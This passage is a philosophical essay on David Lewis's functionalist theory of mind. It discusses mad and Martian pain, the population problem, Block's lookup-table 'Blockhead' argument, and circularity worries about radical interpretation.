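| Mad Martian | Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes | Foot cavities inflate |

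Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, objects that Lewis didn't properly compare the populations he chose with their rivals. Lewis classes the mad Martian with other Martians, a natural kind he belongs to, because membership and natural kind together outweigh either of the other criteria alone. But the human population also meets two criteria, since it is our own population and a natural kind. The population of mad Martians meets two as well, since he belongs to it and is typical of it. If all the criteria have the same weight, the three populations tie, and nothing makes it true that the mad Martian is in pain.

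Alward considers giving less weight to being human and to being typical. That breaks the tie in favor of Martians, but those two criteria then need ranking against each other. Suppose humans belong to a larger genus, and C-fiber firing does in most of its members what it does in the madman. Humanity and the genus are both natural kinds that include him, but he is typical only of the genus, so for him to be in pain, being human has to outweigh being typical. Now take a robot that is typical of robots of its design, which are not a natural kind. For those robots, rather than humanity, to be its population, being typical has to outweigh being human. Alward suspects that Lewis's view can't be saved.

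Alward's argument depends on treating membership as one consideration among others, so that a population could be appropriate for someone outside it. But in 1983 Lewis wrote about what a state does in members of "the kind to which he belongs". If an individual has to belong to the population, humanity is ruled out for both the robot and the mad Martian. The robot case then gives no reason to rank being typical above being human, and the mad Martian counts as a Martian as long as natural kinds outweigh typicality.

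This repair doesn't cover a mad Martian who also belongs to a larger genus in which his wiring is normal. By Lewis's criteria, the genus would be the relevant kind, and the Martian wouldn't be in pain. Lewis could prefer the narrower kind, but he gave no rule for doing so.

### The defective calculator and Karl the fool

In the postscripts of 1983, Lewis extended the theory to beliefs and desires, beginning with the example of a calculator. The Texas Instruments 58C was a mass-produced model with numbered memory registers. A certain hardware state, S, is the state of having the number 6099241494 in register 17, because of what S does in the workings of the 58C. Suppose one 58C has a factory defect. It can still be in state S, but S has different effects in it. Perhaps the key that should recall the number displays something else. If we studied only this machine, we would have no reason to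 say that S stores that number. Lewis thinks we would still say, rightly, that the number is in register 17, because S is the state of storing it there in 58Cs generally.

The example shows that "natural kind" must cover more than things like species. The defective calculator is not typical of 58Cs, but it is typical of calculators with the same defect. If the 58C were not a kind, the defective machines would be the better population to judge it by, and S would not store the number. So a shared design must be enough to make a kind, at least when it explains why the members have the same states. That leaves it unclear which kind an AI model belongs to.

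Karl may be in the same position as the calculator. Suppose most people in a certain brain state, F, apologize a lot, ask for advice and turn down difficult jobs. The best interpretation of human beings identifies F with the belief that one is a fool. Karl is in F, but it makes him give advice and volunteer for difficult jobs. An interpreter who studied only Karl would conclude that he thinks he is clever, but on Lewis's theory he believes he is a fool.

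Two people can therefore behave alike and believe different things. Suppose Anna is in G, the state that in most people is the belief that one is clever, and G has its normal effects in her. F in Karl and G in Anna could produce the same behavior in every possible situation, yet Lewis's theory would still imply that Karl believes he is a fool and Anna believes she is clever. No test of their behavior could reveal this difference. An interpreter who found F in Karl's brain and G in Anna's could not detect it either without knowing what F and G do in most people.

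Imagine a creature with the same brain and behavior as Karl, but from a species in which F usually produces confident behavior. On this theory, the creature believes itself clever, so its belief differs from Karl's. Under the minimal materialism of the 1974 paper, two Karls alike in P must have the same beliefs. This now holds only if P also covers what Karl's kind is and how its other members work.

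Some philosophers who accept mad pain doubt that mad belief is possible. Pain has a characteristic feeling, and we can imagine someone having that feeling but reacting to it oddly. The belief that one is a fool doesn't seem to have a characteristic feeling. Suppose Karl gets into F only when he eats beetroot, sincerely denies that he is a fool, is astonished whenever he makes a mistake, and never draws any conclusion from F. It is hard to see in what sense he believes he is a fool. One might conclude that a state is a particular belief only if it plays that belief's role in the person who has it, even if the same isn't true of pain.

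In 1983 Lewis allowed that, in rare cases, a mental state could fail entirely to play its role. He was more guarded in *Reduction of Mind*, where he allows for a madman but adds that stories about strange mental states eventually stop making sense, because the states lose their claim to the names we give them. He thought our use of the words doesn't determine exactly where this happens. This view would let him deny that the Karl who eats beetroot believes himself a fool, while accepting milder cases. For example, ridicule and failure might put Karl into F, as they do other people, and F might make him gloomy, but he would respond with a lifelong show of confidence. This Karl would be much like the resolute deceiver, and even people who reject mad belief might agree that he thinks he is a fool.

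### How other people affect what Karl feels

If a state is pain because of what it does in other members of a population, changes in the population might change who is in pain. Suppose a madman is in a state that plays the pain role in nearly everyone else but the hunger role in him. It sends him to the kitchen and goes away when he eats. According to Lewis, he is in pain. If he then killed everyone who is wired normally, he would no longer be exceptional, so the state should now be hunger. His pain would have ended without any change in his own body. Having a great many children with his wiring might have the same effect.

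At the end of *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis insists that having pain and feeling pain are the same thing, so a theory of what makes a state pain is also a theory of how it feels. If the killings turned the madman's state into hunger, they would also change how it felt, so Lewis could not reply that the madman feels the same as before and only the name of his state has changed.

Elliott cites a similar objection that Joseph Owens raised in 1986. In Owens's example, Mary has the same physiology in different possible worlds but lives in a different community in each. In one community, the physical state she is in plays the role of pain, and in another a different state does. It seems absurd that she should be in pain only in the first community.

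Both objections assume that the population consists of people alive at the time or living in one community, but Lewis's population is much larger. Elliott takes it to include everyone who has ever lived or will live, so the madman's victims would still belong to it after their deaths. Lewis also includes "might-have-been counterparts", people who could have existed with bodies like ours and under similar laws of nature. In a population this large, a massacre or a move to another community makes almost no difference to what is typical.

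Elliott gives other reasons for including merely possible people. Most beliefs that a human being could have are ones nobody has ever had. Perhaps nobody has ever believed that exactly 11,412 swans are asleep in Geneva. Some brain state would presumably be this belief, and we can say which only by considering what people would do if they were in it. There might also have been a world where only one person ever felt pain, and he might have sought it out and felt it when someone tickled his feet. His state can count as pain only if we compare him with people who might have existed.

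But Lewis included people in other worlds in the population "only to an extent that does not make the actual majority exceptional". Elliott thinks this limit excludes the lone madman and leaves Lewis open to a version of the objection about children. In one of Elliott's examples, only four people are ever in a certain physical state. It has its normal effects in three of them and odd effects in the fourth, Slim. Then an evil scientist makes a dozen clones of Slim on a remote island. If only actual people counted, the state would no longer be what it was in the original three, although nothing in or near them had changed. Lewis's limit has the same result, because people wired like Slim are now the actual majority. Elliott would drop the limit and consider what is typical across all the worlds close to ours, where a dozen clones on an island would hardly matter.

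On each of these replies, Karl's state of mind depends on more than Karl himself. Two creatures with identical bodies could still differ in what they feel if they belonged to species that work differently. Lewis accepts this because he thinks a theory of mind has to accommodate two intuitions that can't both be fully right. One is that a mental state can occasionally lack its normal causes and effects, as in the case of the calculator. The other is that Karl's mental states are intrinsic to him, so they shouldn't depend on anyone else's. Lewis keeps part of each. Karl's pain is a state inside Karl, but what makes it pain is partly what that state does in others. This dependence is limited, because most members of any population must be unexceptional.

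If pain depends only on what happens inside a creature, we must decide which internal facts matter. If the causal role of the creature's states matters, the madman is not in pain, and if their physical makeup matters, the Martian is not. Denying that the madman is in pain seems the least bad option, and denying that mad belief is possible seems easier still. But it would be harder to deny that the paralytic has beliefs, because he plainly does, even though his inner states also lack their usual effects on behavior.

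### When the choice of kind is unclear

Karl belongs to more than one kind. Elliott notes that Lewis allowed the appropriate population to be a natural subgroup of a species. Suppose that Karl belongs to a hereditary group that makes up one percent of humanity, and that F usually produces confident behavior in this group. Karl then believes he is a fool if we judge him as a human being, but believes he is clever if we judge him as a member of the group. The first verdict is favored by the fact that humanity is our own species, and the second by the fact that Karl is typical of the group.

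Lewis concedes that his criteria will not settle every case of this kind, and that Karl's beliefs are indeterminate wherever the best interpretations differ. He describes two ways we could still talk about those beliefs. We could credit Karl only with the attitudes that all of the best interpretations assign, and say nothing about whether he thinks he is a fool. Or, more daringly, we could credit him with every attitude that any of them assigns, and say that he thinks he is a fool and also thinks he is clever. Lewis compares this to deciding what is true in a story that contradicts itself.

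Lewis also concedes that human brains might turn out to differ so much that the relevant kind contains only Karl and versions of Karl who might have existed. His 1983 correction would then matter little. He still preferred to accept this result only if the facts required it, rather than assume from the start that each person should have a separate interpretation.

Defenders of the theory can treat this indeterminacy as an advantage. In a population halfway through splitting into two species, a certain state might play the pain role on one side of the mountains and the hunger role on the other. If a mad animal near the pass is in that state, it seems plausible that there is no fact about whether it is in pain. Lewis's theory explains why, because even if we knew everything about the animal's body and about what the state does on each side, it would still be unclear which population to compare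 the animal with. The choice of kind makes no difference to an animal that is typical of every kind it might belong to, so this indeterminacy affects only exceptional creatures.

Elliott argues that allowing exceptions makes the indeterminacy much wider, even once we have settled on the population. Suppose there are six mice with five neurons each, and every neuron is of type a or type b. Mouse 1 has five a-neurons, mouse 2 has four, and so on down to mouse 6, which has none. The mice have only two mental states, which we can call fear and hunger. Frightened mice typically hide and hungry mice typically look for food.

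| Mouse | a-neurons | Behavior | Natural grouping | Rival grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Hides | Fear | Fear |
| 2 | 4 | Hides | Fear | Fear |
| 3 | 3 | Hides | Fear | Hunger |
| 4 | 2 | Looks for food | Hunger | Hunger |
| 5 | 1 | Looks for food | Hunger | Hunger |
| 6 | 0 | Looks for food | Hunger | Fear |

The natural grouping identifies fear with having mostly a-neurons, and every mouse then behaves as the theory says it should. The rival grouping identifies fear with having five, four or no a-neurons. On this grouping, mouse 3 is hungry but hides, and mouse 6 is frightened but looks for food. If the theory allows one exception for each mental state, both groupings satisfy it. Similar groupings can reverse the mental state of any other mouse, so there is no fact about what any mouse feels.

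Exchanging one person for another makes even less difference in a population of billions. Suppose we alter the state of having firing C-fibers so that Karl doesn't count as being in it when his fibers fire, while Anna counts as being in it when hers don't. The altered state has the same typical causes and effects as the original, so Lewis's definition doesn't determine which of them is pain. We could do the same for any person and any mental state.

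The obvious remedy, preferring the interpretation with the fewest exceptions, would rule out the cases that led Lewis to bring in populations. Whenever Karl is an exception, we can redefine the physical state to leave him out, which gives an interpretation with one fewer exception. Karl could then have only the beliefs we would assign him if we considered him alone.

Elliott's other remedy is to prefer interpretations that identify mental states with natural physical states. Having mostly a-neurons is more natural than having five, four or none. Lewis's presumption in favor of natural contents doesn't do this, because the rival grouping changes only which brain states have which contents. The remedy depends on human brains being alike enough, but after some injuries a brain region that normally handles one sense takes over the work of another. If we insist on the most natural state, we may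 have to deny that someone with a rewired brain sees. Elliott suggests balancing naturalness against the number of exceptions, but doubts that anyone has a usable measure of how natural a brain state is.

Elliott takes this as a reason to refine Lewis's theory, not to abandon it. The altered C-fiber state shouldn't trouble Lewis much, since its definition has to mention Karl and Anna by name, which makes it less natural than plain C-fiber firing on any reasonable measure. The person with the rewired brain is a harder case, because the physical state that includes her is only somewhat less natural than the one that leaves her out.

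## Systems that behave alike but work differently inside

Anyone who rejects mad belief will reject Lewis's view that Karl and Anna could behave alike in every situation and still believe different things. A better-known argument for the same conclusion, that behavior alone doesn't fix belief, doesn't compare anyone with a population. It concerns behavioral duplicates, which are two systems that would behave alike in every possible circumstance.

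1. Two systems that work very differently inside could be behavioral duplicates.
2. One system in such a pair could have beliefs that the other lacks.
3. So a system's behavior, including what it would do in circumstances it never meets, does not settle what it believes.

If behavior settled belief, behavioral duplicates could never differ in belief. Lewis's resolute deceiver seems to be a counterexample, since he would behave exactly like someone who sincerely held the opinions he pretends to hold. But both men plainly think, so a behaviorist could fall back on the weaker claim that the right behavior guarantees that there is a thinker behind it. This claim is harder to refute with the usual examples because, although someone can pretend not to think, it seems that anything able to pretend perfectly to think would have to be thinking.

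### A machine that looks up its answers

The American philosopher Ned Block set out to refute that claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He started from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. Because judges can be gullible or prejudiced, Block removed them from the test. In his improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being clever.

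Block then imagined a machine with this capacity. A team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. When someone types "Did you sleep well?", the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that opens with this question and prints its second line. When the person answers, it picks a conversation that opens with those three lines and prints the fourth. In a tidier version, the programmers store the replies in a tree, with one reply for each point a conversation could reach, and the machine follows the branches.

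Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and put it there. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's games are brilliant, though he may know almost nothing about chess. Block would call the machine equally unintelligent even if its list had come together by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because all it does is search that list.

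Block admits that a machine that can talk sensibly for an hour does not yet duplicate any particular person. He suggests that the programmers could imitate Aunt Bertha by using a complete psychological theory of her to work out exactly what she would say. He also extends the idea from typing to the whole body. Our senses can register only so many differences, so a life of limited length contains a finite number of possible sequences of stimulation. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson (2007) describe such a system, a twin who looks like Jones but has a chip inside that lists Jones's response to every sequence of stimuli he could receive in 150 years. Philosophers call this twin Blockhead. Blockhead would fail a test that lasted longer than its list covers, but this does not distinguish it from Jones, who would die before the test ended.

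### A body worked from Mars

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a similar case in *Sense and Content* (1983). He imagined The Body, a human body with no brain, and a computer on Mars that controls its movements. In the passage that Byrne quotes, the computer holds a "vast but finite number of conditionals", which specify what a typical human would do given each past history and present stimulation. The Body would seem normal to anyone who met it. Peacocke concluded that The Body has no beliefs or desires and is "just a Martian marionette".

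The Body is unusual because it is controlled from far away and its controller works from a list. A system could have one of these features without the other.

| How the controller works | Controller in the head | Controller on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up stored responses | Blockhead | The Body |
| Its states affect each other as a person's do | Ordinary person | Person whose brain is on Mars |

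Byrne finds Peacocke's verdict debatable and thinks the Martians are a distraction. If we shrank the computer to the size of a brain and put it in The Body's skull, he argues, our considered opinion about The Body's mental life should not change. Distance does seem irrelevant, since Karl would presumably keep his beliefs if surgeons moved his brain to Mars and kept it in perfect contact with his nerves.

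Byrne also explains why an interpreter should not need to know whether thinking beings control the subject. The Martians might be marionettes controlled from Venus, and the Venusians marionettes controlled from Pluto. An interpreter who did need to know this could not finish interpreting the subject on Earth without settling who thinks on every planet in the chain.

Some philosophers still think it matters whether the cause of a system's behavior is inside it. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson describe a view they call input-output functionalism, on which anything has a mind if the right connections between stimuli and behavior hold because of what is inside it. Someone with this view can deny that a puppet has beliefs, but not that Blockhead does. Blockhead is the more difficult case because its own chip produces its responses.

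### How large the table would be

Suppose every message has 100 characters chosen from 50 symbols, with short messages padded with spaces. There are then 50¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁷⁰, possible messages, and the lookup table needs an entry for each. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if we could store an entry on every atom, we would need about 10⁹⁰ universes to hold a table that covers only one message of conversation.

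The reply to a second message can depend on the first, so the table needs an entry for every pair of messages, about 10 to the power 340 in all. Each further message multiplies the total by 10 to the power 170. The table for two messages already has more entries than the volume of the observable universe measured in the smallest units that physicists use, which McDermott (2013) gives as about 10 to the power 185 in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*.

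Most of those messages are gibberish, but excluding them doesn't help much. Block supposes that there are only 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, giving 10^1,500 possible conversations.

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. The claim that sensible replies are enough for thought is about what thought is, so a single conceivable counterexample refutes it. He adds that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a head. According to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot object that the machine's logical possibility is relevant only if Turing meant to define thinking. If he meant that whatever passes his test in the actual world thinks, a machine that can't exist is no counterexample.

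Lewis can't dismiss Blockhead for being too big to exist. He tested his own theory on madmen and Martians without asking whether there are any, so he accepts imaginary cases as evidence about the concept of belief.

The size of a complete table matters more to someone who has to interpret a real system. If a system of ordinary size can talk sensibly about whatever comes up, we can know without looking inside that it isn't consulting a complete table. That goes for a language model too, although we would have to look inside to learn what it does instead. Block suggests that a smaller table with some clever tricks might do as well as an ordinary person, who gets bored and misreads things. McDermott answers that the tricks would supply the intelligence. In his example, a judge says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The full table needs a separate branch for every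 name the judge might have given. A programmer can merge these branches by adding a memory slot that stores the name. But the machine then has an inner state that is caused by hearing the name and leads to the right answer later, which is much more like a belief than anything in the table.

### Does the table machine have beliefs?

McDermott also doubts that the full table is as stupid as it looks. He supposes that scientists may one day write a program that models a human mind well enough to have mental states, except perhaps conscious feelings. An automatic procedure could then rewrite that program, step by step, into one that looks up the same outputs in a table. The table would be an optimized version of the model, and McDermott thinks we should credit it with whatever mental states we credited to the original. He thinks we have the contrary intuition because we look at the small search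 program and ignore the table.

The weak point is the assumption that such rewriting preserves mental states as well as outputs. Suppose a program adds 347 and 702 whenever someone asks for the sum, and an optimizer replaces the addition with the stored answer, 1,049. The output is the same, but the program no longer adds. If the optimizer did this to every step of the model's reasoning, we would have a reason to say that the model no longer reasoned. McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss the table's intelligence out of hand. That seems right, because it is hard to say at which step of the rewriting the mind would disappear.

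Dennett seems to have another way to exclude the table. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs to centers of gravity and holds that when we interpret people as acting on beliefs and desires, we discern a pattern in what they do. Such a pattern is real if it lets us describe the facts more briefly than by listing them. For example, "the squares of the first million whole numbers" describes a very long list in a few words. A table with 10 to the power 170 entries for a single message is far from brief.

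But the pattern is in the behavior, and Blockhead behaves exactly as Jones does. Any brief description in terms of beliefs and desires that predicts Jones's behavior will predict Blockhead's equally well, just as a list of square numbers follows the same rule whether a machine calculates them or reads them from memory. Only Blockhead's mechanism lacks a brief description. If Dennett's test is only whether the best way to predict a system's behavior is to treat it as a believer, Blockhead passes.

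At a conference in 1978, Dennett replied to Block by adding the condition that a system must produce its sensible replies without an exponential explosion, in which each further step multiplies the resources needed. Block answered that this condition gives up the view he was attacking, because whether a system avoids an explosion depends on how it works inside. His claim, which he calls psychologism, was that a system's inner workings matter.

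Block also thought the condition was a bad one. If it requires a system to avoid combinatorial explosions altogether, people may fail it, because human thinking may only postpone an explosion for long enough to get by. If postponing is enough, some version of the table might pass. Other dubious thinkers avoid explosions entirely. He imagined a computer that controls a robot by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It would do what you would do in any situation, and its work would not multiply as the conversation went on, because it would keep solving the same equations. Block thought such a machine would be calculating what you do when you do philosophy, without doing any philosophy itself.

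### What Lewis's theory implies

*Reduction of Mind* mentions neither case. Lewis probably knew of both, since Block and Byrne each thank him at the end of their papers. But we have to infer his verdicts from his theory, which requires an inner state that comes close enough to playing the role of a system of beliefs and desires.

The Body on its own has no such state, because it has no brain. Counting it as human doesn't help, since human beliefs are presumably brain states and The Body isn't in any of them. If we treat The Body and the distant computer as one system, the question is whether a table can have beliefs, so the answer must be the same as for Blockhead.

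Blockhead has one inner state that changes, its current position in the table. Suppose dark clouds move it to a position that makes its hand lift an umbrella. We can assign this position the belief that rain is coming. We can do the same for every other position, giving each one the beliefs Jones would have after the same experiences. No two histories lead to the same position, so these assignments never conflict. They satisfy the principles of fit as well as an interpretation of Jones does. Since Lewis assigned content to the system as a whole, this may be all he required. If so, Blockhead has beliefs, and requiring an inner state adds little beyond requiring that the controller be inside.

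Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson think that common sense requires more. If I believe that the shop closes on Sundays and learn that today is Sunday, the two beliefs together cause me to believe that the shop is closed. In Blockhead, the past determines only which entry is active, and the entry's contents were there from the beginning. They compare this to a roast duck recipe that ends by referring the cook to a separate sauce recipe, whose contents don't depend on the duck.

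Suppose Blockhead has read a timetable, and we alter the entry in its table that makes it say "My train leaves at five" so that it says "six". It will still set off in time for five, because that response is in a separate entry. If we changed Jones's belief about the train, his plans would change too. A defender could answer that we altered the wrong thing. If we moved Blockhead to the position in the table it would have reached after reading "six", everything it did from then on would fit a train at six. So the whole position behaves like a whole state of mind, but no part of it behaves like the belief about the train.

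This matters for Lewis because he defined mental states partly by their relations to one another. On this view, as Block notes in *Troubles with Functionalism*, a system could have all the right connections between stimuli and behavior and still lack a desire, because it lacks inner states that are related in the right way. Even the small medicine bottle example needed three states, whereas Blockhead has only its position.

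We could still invent the missing states. We could define the desire for relief from pain as being in any of the positions in which Jones would want relief. This state has roughly the right causes and effects. But the positions have nothing in common physically, and we could pick them out only by consulting our interpretation of Jones. To deal with his mice, Elliott suggested that mental states should be fairly natural physical states. If we add this requirement to Lewis's theory, Blockhead has no desire for relief, and probably no beliefs. Without it, Blockhead has nearly all of Jones's mental states. Lewis might have been content to leave the matter open, as he did with "dephlogisticated air", but the intuition that Blockhead doesn't think is much firmer than any we have about that case.

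Lewis's account should treat Block's particle calculator differently. If it tracks Jones's brain in enough detail, it has separate states that are related to one another as Jones's brain states are, and Lewis allowed that silicon could fill those roles. Block denies that the causal relations in some such simulators mirror those among mental states. His clearest example is a robot containing a small person who speaks only Chinese and uses a manual of your psychology to deduce which noises you would make. Whether the example works depends on how the person makes these deductions. If the manual has the person update a record of each of your beliefs and use it to work out the next, it is hard to see which causal relation is missing.

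### Thin and thick conditions

Anyone who denies that Blockhead has beliefs accepts some condition on how a believer must work inside. These conditions vary greatly in how much they require.

A weak condition on internal processing rules out a few strange mechanisms, such as a complete lookup table, and otherwise lets behavior determine what a system believes. Block's psychologism requires only this much. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them and enjoy their movies, and that psychologists then discover that their minds work differently from ours. Perhaps Martians reason directly with the sentences of their language, while we first translate ours into a sort of logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that Martians don't think. He claims only that some kinds of processing can't produce thought, and he doubts that there is any one kind that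 always does.

A thick condition demands a particular architecture. Someone might hold that only neurons can support beliefs, or that a believer must have sentences in the head, as Lewis's Strawman thinks. A thick condition easily excludes Blockhead, but it may also exclude the Martians. It needs a better defense than our intuitions about lookup tables, because a thin condition explains those just as well.

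Lewis requires a system with beliefs to have states with roughly the right causes and effects, but not any particular material or form of representation. His condition also allows many differences in mechanism. *Reduction of Mind* describes two calculators that store the digit to be carried in different registers, because a switch is set differently in each. Lewis recommends saying that the same state does the carrying in both machines, namely the state of whichever register the switch selects.

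The weaker the condition, the more an interpreter can learn from behavior. If a complete table were the only mechanism to rule out, the interpreter could rely on behavior again, because the table would be too large to fit in any system of ordinary size. But real systems may look up some answers and work out others. People do this too, since most of us remember that seven eights are fifty-six but have to calculate seventeen nineteens. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson point out that someone who can find square roots only by consulting a list doesn't fully understand what a square root is. Behavior can reveal a partial table like this, because the person will be stuck when asked for a root that isn't on the list. No question could reveal Blockhead's table, because it has no gaps.

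## Whether evidence and choices must be known before beliefs

Blockhead's designers can list stimuli and responses in purely physical terms, but Lewis's principles for interpreting Karl also refer to his evidence and his options. Charity assigns him the beliefs his evidence supports, and Rationalization requires his action to be the best of those open to him. But light from a coil of rope in a dim shed might give one man evidence of a rope and another, who is terrified of snakes, evidence of a snake. Options raise the same difficulty. If a door is unlocked but Karl is sure it is locked, he won't consider walking through it. In both cases, we seem to need to know what Karl believes before we can use the principles to find out.

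### The circularity objection

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson 2021) sets two conditions for any account that derives the mind from physical facts. Under the deviance condition, the account must exclude every possible world that is physically just like ours but in which Karl, the person being interpreted, believes something different, or nothing. Under the circularity condition, it must not rest on mental facts that it leaves unexplained. For example, an account that defined the meanings of words by speakers' intentions would also have to explain intentions.

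Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think Charity can't meet the circularity condition by itself. Suppose Karl hears a growl. To work out how confident he should be that a dog is behind the fence, an interpreter must know what he took the sound to be and how likely he already thought a dog was, given a sound like that, and both are facts about Karl's mind. They conclude that Lewis has to start from Rationalization, which at least begins with raw behavior.

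In 1974 Lewis wrote as if P included the history of Karl's evidence. In *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*, the philosopher Adam Pautz objects that this evidence depends on Karl's experiences, which have content. Suppose Karl reaches for a round thing. We could interpret him as believing that a saucer of mud is in front of him and wanting it for its own sake. Charity counts against this partly because Karl has an experience as of something round. But that experience already represents the world as containing a round thing. Pautz argues that if experiences help to determine what Karl believes, his beliefs can't in turn determine what he experiences. So experiences must get their content in some other way.

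Williams (2020), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, follows this order in his theory, explaining perceptions and intentions first, then beliefs and desires, and then language. Philosophers call the content of perceptions and intentions source intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. Once that content is fixed, the interpreter knows Karl's evidence and options, and can look for the beliefs and desires that make him most responsive to his reasons.

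### Ways to settle what Karl perceives

A first stage needs a rule for the content of perceptions, and one candidate appeals to their causes. In a simple version, which Pautz draws from Lewis's remark about round things, a state is an experience of something round if the presence of something round would cause it in members of the relevant population, across a suitable range of cases.

The difficulty is that every experience has a chain of causes. Pautz (2021), in *Consciousness Meets Lewisian Interpretation Theory*, imagines a planet where all surfaces are black or white. Every black object has a red object sealed inside it, and every white object has a green one. A fast chemical process links the inner and outer colors, and nobody can open the objects. When Karl looks at a black object, his brain state depends on both the black surface and the red interior. Neither the causal rule nor anything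 Karl does determines which color he experiences. Pautz thinks it can't be indeterminate whether something looks black or red to Karl. This is a serious problem for a theory of what experiences are like. It matters less for Karl's evidence about the objects, since on this planet anything black outside is also red inside.

Another rule appeals to biological function. A smoke alarm has the function of detecting smoke even when burnt toast sets it off, and natural selection can similarly give a brain state the function of responding to something in particular. Williams adopts a theory of this kind from the philosopher Karen Neander. Pautz (2021), discussing Williams's book, illustrates it with Sally, an ancestor of ours without language, who sees a ripe tomato and picks it. One of her inner states has the function of responding to round things that reflect red light, so her evidence is that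 such a thing is there. Another has the function of moving her hand in a certain direction, so her decision is to make that movement.

This makes Sally's evidence depend on history. Suppose particles came together by chance to form an exact duplicate of Sally in an otherwise lifeless world. The duplicate would move as Sally does, but none of her states would have a function. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams accepts that the duplicate's experience would give her no reason to believe that there was a round thing in front of her. We may be tempted to think otherwise, but Williams says we are equally tempted to think that something red is supposed to trigger her experience, which is false if she has no functions. Pautz finds it hard to accept that she would have no reason for the belief, because the tomato would look the same to her as it does to Sally.

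Mixed histories are also a problem. In another of Pautz's cases, a certain brain state has the function of tracking blue in Harry's species and yellow in Sally's, because their skies are different colors. They have a son, Karl, who is born without eyes but with a complete visual cortex. When he goes into that state and hallucinates a color, his ancestry doesn't determine whether the color is blue or yellow.

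Pautz's own proposal starts from conscious experience. When Sally looks at the tomato, it seems to her that something red and round is there. Pautz thinks this content is inseparable from what the experience is like and that the brain alone determines it. On this view, the duplicate has the same evidence as Sally. The experience gives Sally a reason to believe the thing is there, and the best interpretation credits her with beliefs that match her reasons. But an interpreter would have to know about a creature's consciousness before working out its beliefs, which would be hard with an octopus and harder with a language model. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson add that knowing what Karl experiences would still not reveal how likely he thought various things were before the experience.

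### Solving for everything together

Elliott denies that Lewis needs a first stage. Lewis defined mental states as a group, as in his example with L, M and N. Elliott includes experiences and intentions in that group, along with beliefs and desires. Simultaneous equations work in a similar way. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, neither equation gives x by itself, but we don't have to find y first, because together they give x = 6 and y = 4. Likewise, an interpreter can look for contents for all of Karl's states that together make sense of the states' causes and effects.

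On this view, a state counts as an experience of something round partly because round things typically cause it. The state should also lead people to believe that something round is there and to act accordingly. If people in that state handled the thing as though it had corners, the state would be a worse candidate for an experience of something round. On Elliott's approach, an interpretation of the man in the shed can also use his fear of snakes to help explain why he saw one. A theory that settles the man's evidence first can't use his fear in this way.

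This answers the charge of circularity, because the definition doesn't use any of the mental words it defines. But simultaneous equations can have more than one solution. If we know only that x + y = 10 and 2x + 2y = 20, x could be anything. Lewis found perverse interpretations of Karl even with his evidence held fixed, and letting the evidence vary can only add to them. Elliott replies that sensory inputs constrain the network at one end and behavior constrains it at the other. The sensory constraint consists of causal links between things in the world and states inside Karl, so Elliott's interpreter still needs a constraint beyond behavior, though the theory applies it together with the others instead of beforehand.

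Pautz's black-and-white planet remains a problem, since Karl's later beliefs and actions don't help us choose between black and red. Elliott concedes that Lewis never gave a complete theory of how experience reduces to physical facts, but replies that nobody else has either.

### The option-fatalist

Options need the same treatment as evidence. Williams imagines an option-fatalist, who is always certain that the only thing she can do is the thing she then does. Suppose Karl sits through a dull lecture. We would normally say that he could have left but didn't want to offend the speaker. If he is an option-fatalist, he thought staying was his only option, and a sole option is automatically the best one. We could interpret anyone this way, whatever they did, and Rationalization would never count against it. We could then learn nothing from their behavior about what they wanted.

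Williams avoids this by settling people's options before their beliefs. Elliott doubts that anyone can do so, because Karl's options depend partly on what he thinks he can do. Elliott also argues that it is unnecessary. Karl has often left rooms, changed his mind halfway to the shops, and watched other people do the same. Someone who started with reasonable opinions and learned from a life like that would not conclude that he could never act differently. We can be confident of this without first knowing exactly what Karl has seen.

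The reply works for Karl, but it relies on an assumption about which opinions a person might reasonably start with. We know much less about which starting opinions would be reasonable for a creature very different from us, so the fatalist interpretation would be harder to dismiss for it.

### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

If Charity can't get started without knowledge of Karl's mind, Rationalization might have to determine his beliefs and desires by itself. Representation theorems seem to show how it could, since they derive an agent's beliefs and desires from preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that every existing theorem has at least one of these faults:

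- **Underdetermination:** The theorem yields several probability functions that disagree even about which propositions are more probable, so a rational agent's preferences are compatible with conflicting interpretations of the agent's beliefs.
- **Inapplicability:** The theorem places such heavy demands on preferences that no actual agent, and not even an ideally rational one, comes close to meeting them.
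- **Inaccessibility:** The theorem involves preferences about things that the interpreter could not know how the agent ranks from the physical truths alone.

The theorem for Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which both Lewis and Davidson admired, leaves probabilities and values underdetermined, because preferences in that theory generally determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its value. For example, suppose that Karl cares only about whether it snows tomorrow, and that we put the value of the day, before he knows the weather, at zero.

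| Interpretation | Outcome | Probability | Value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Snow | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| A | No snow | 0.6 | −2 | −1.2 |
| B | Snow | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| B | No snow | 0.2 | −6 | −1.2 |

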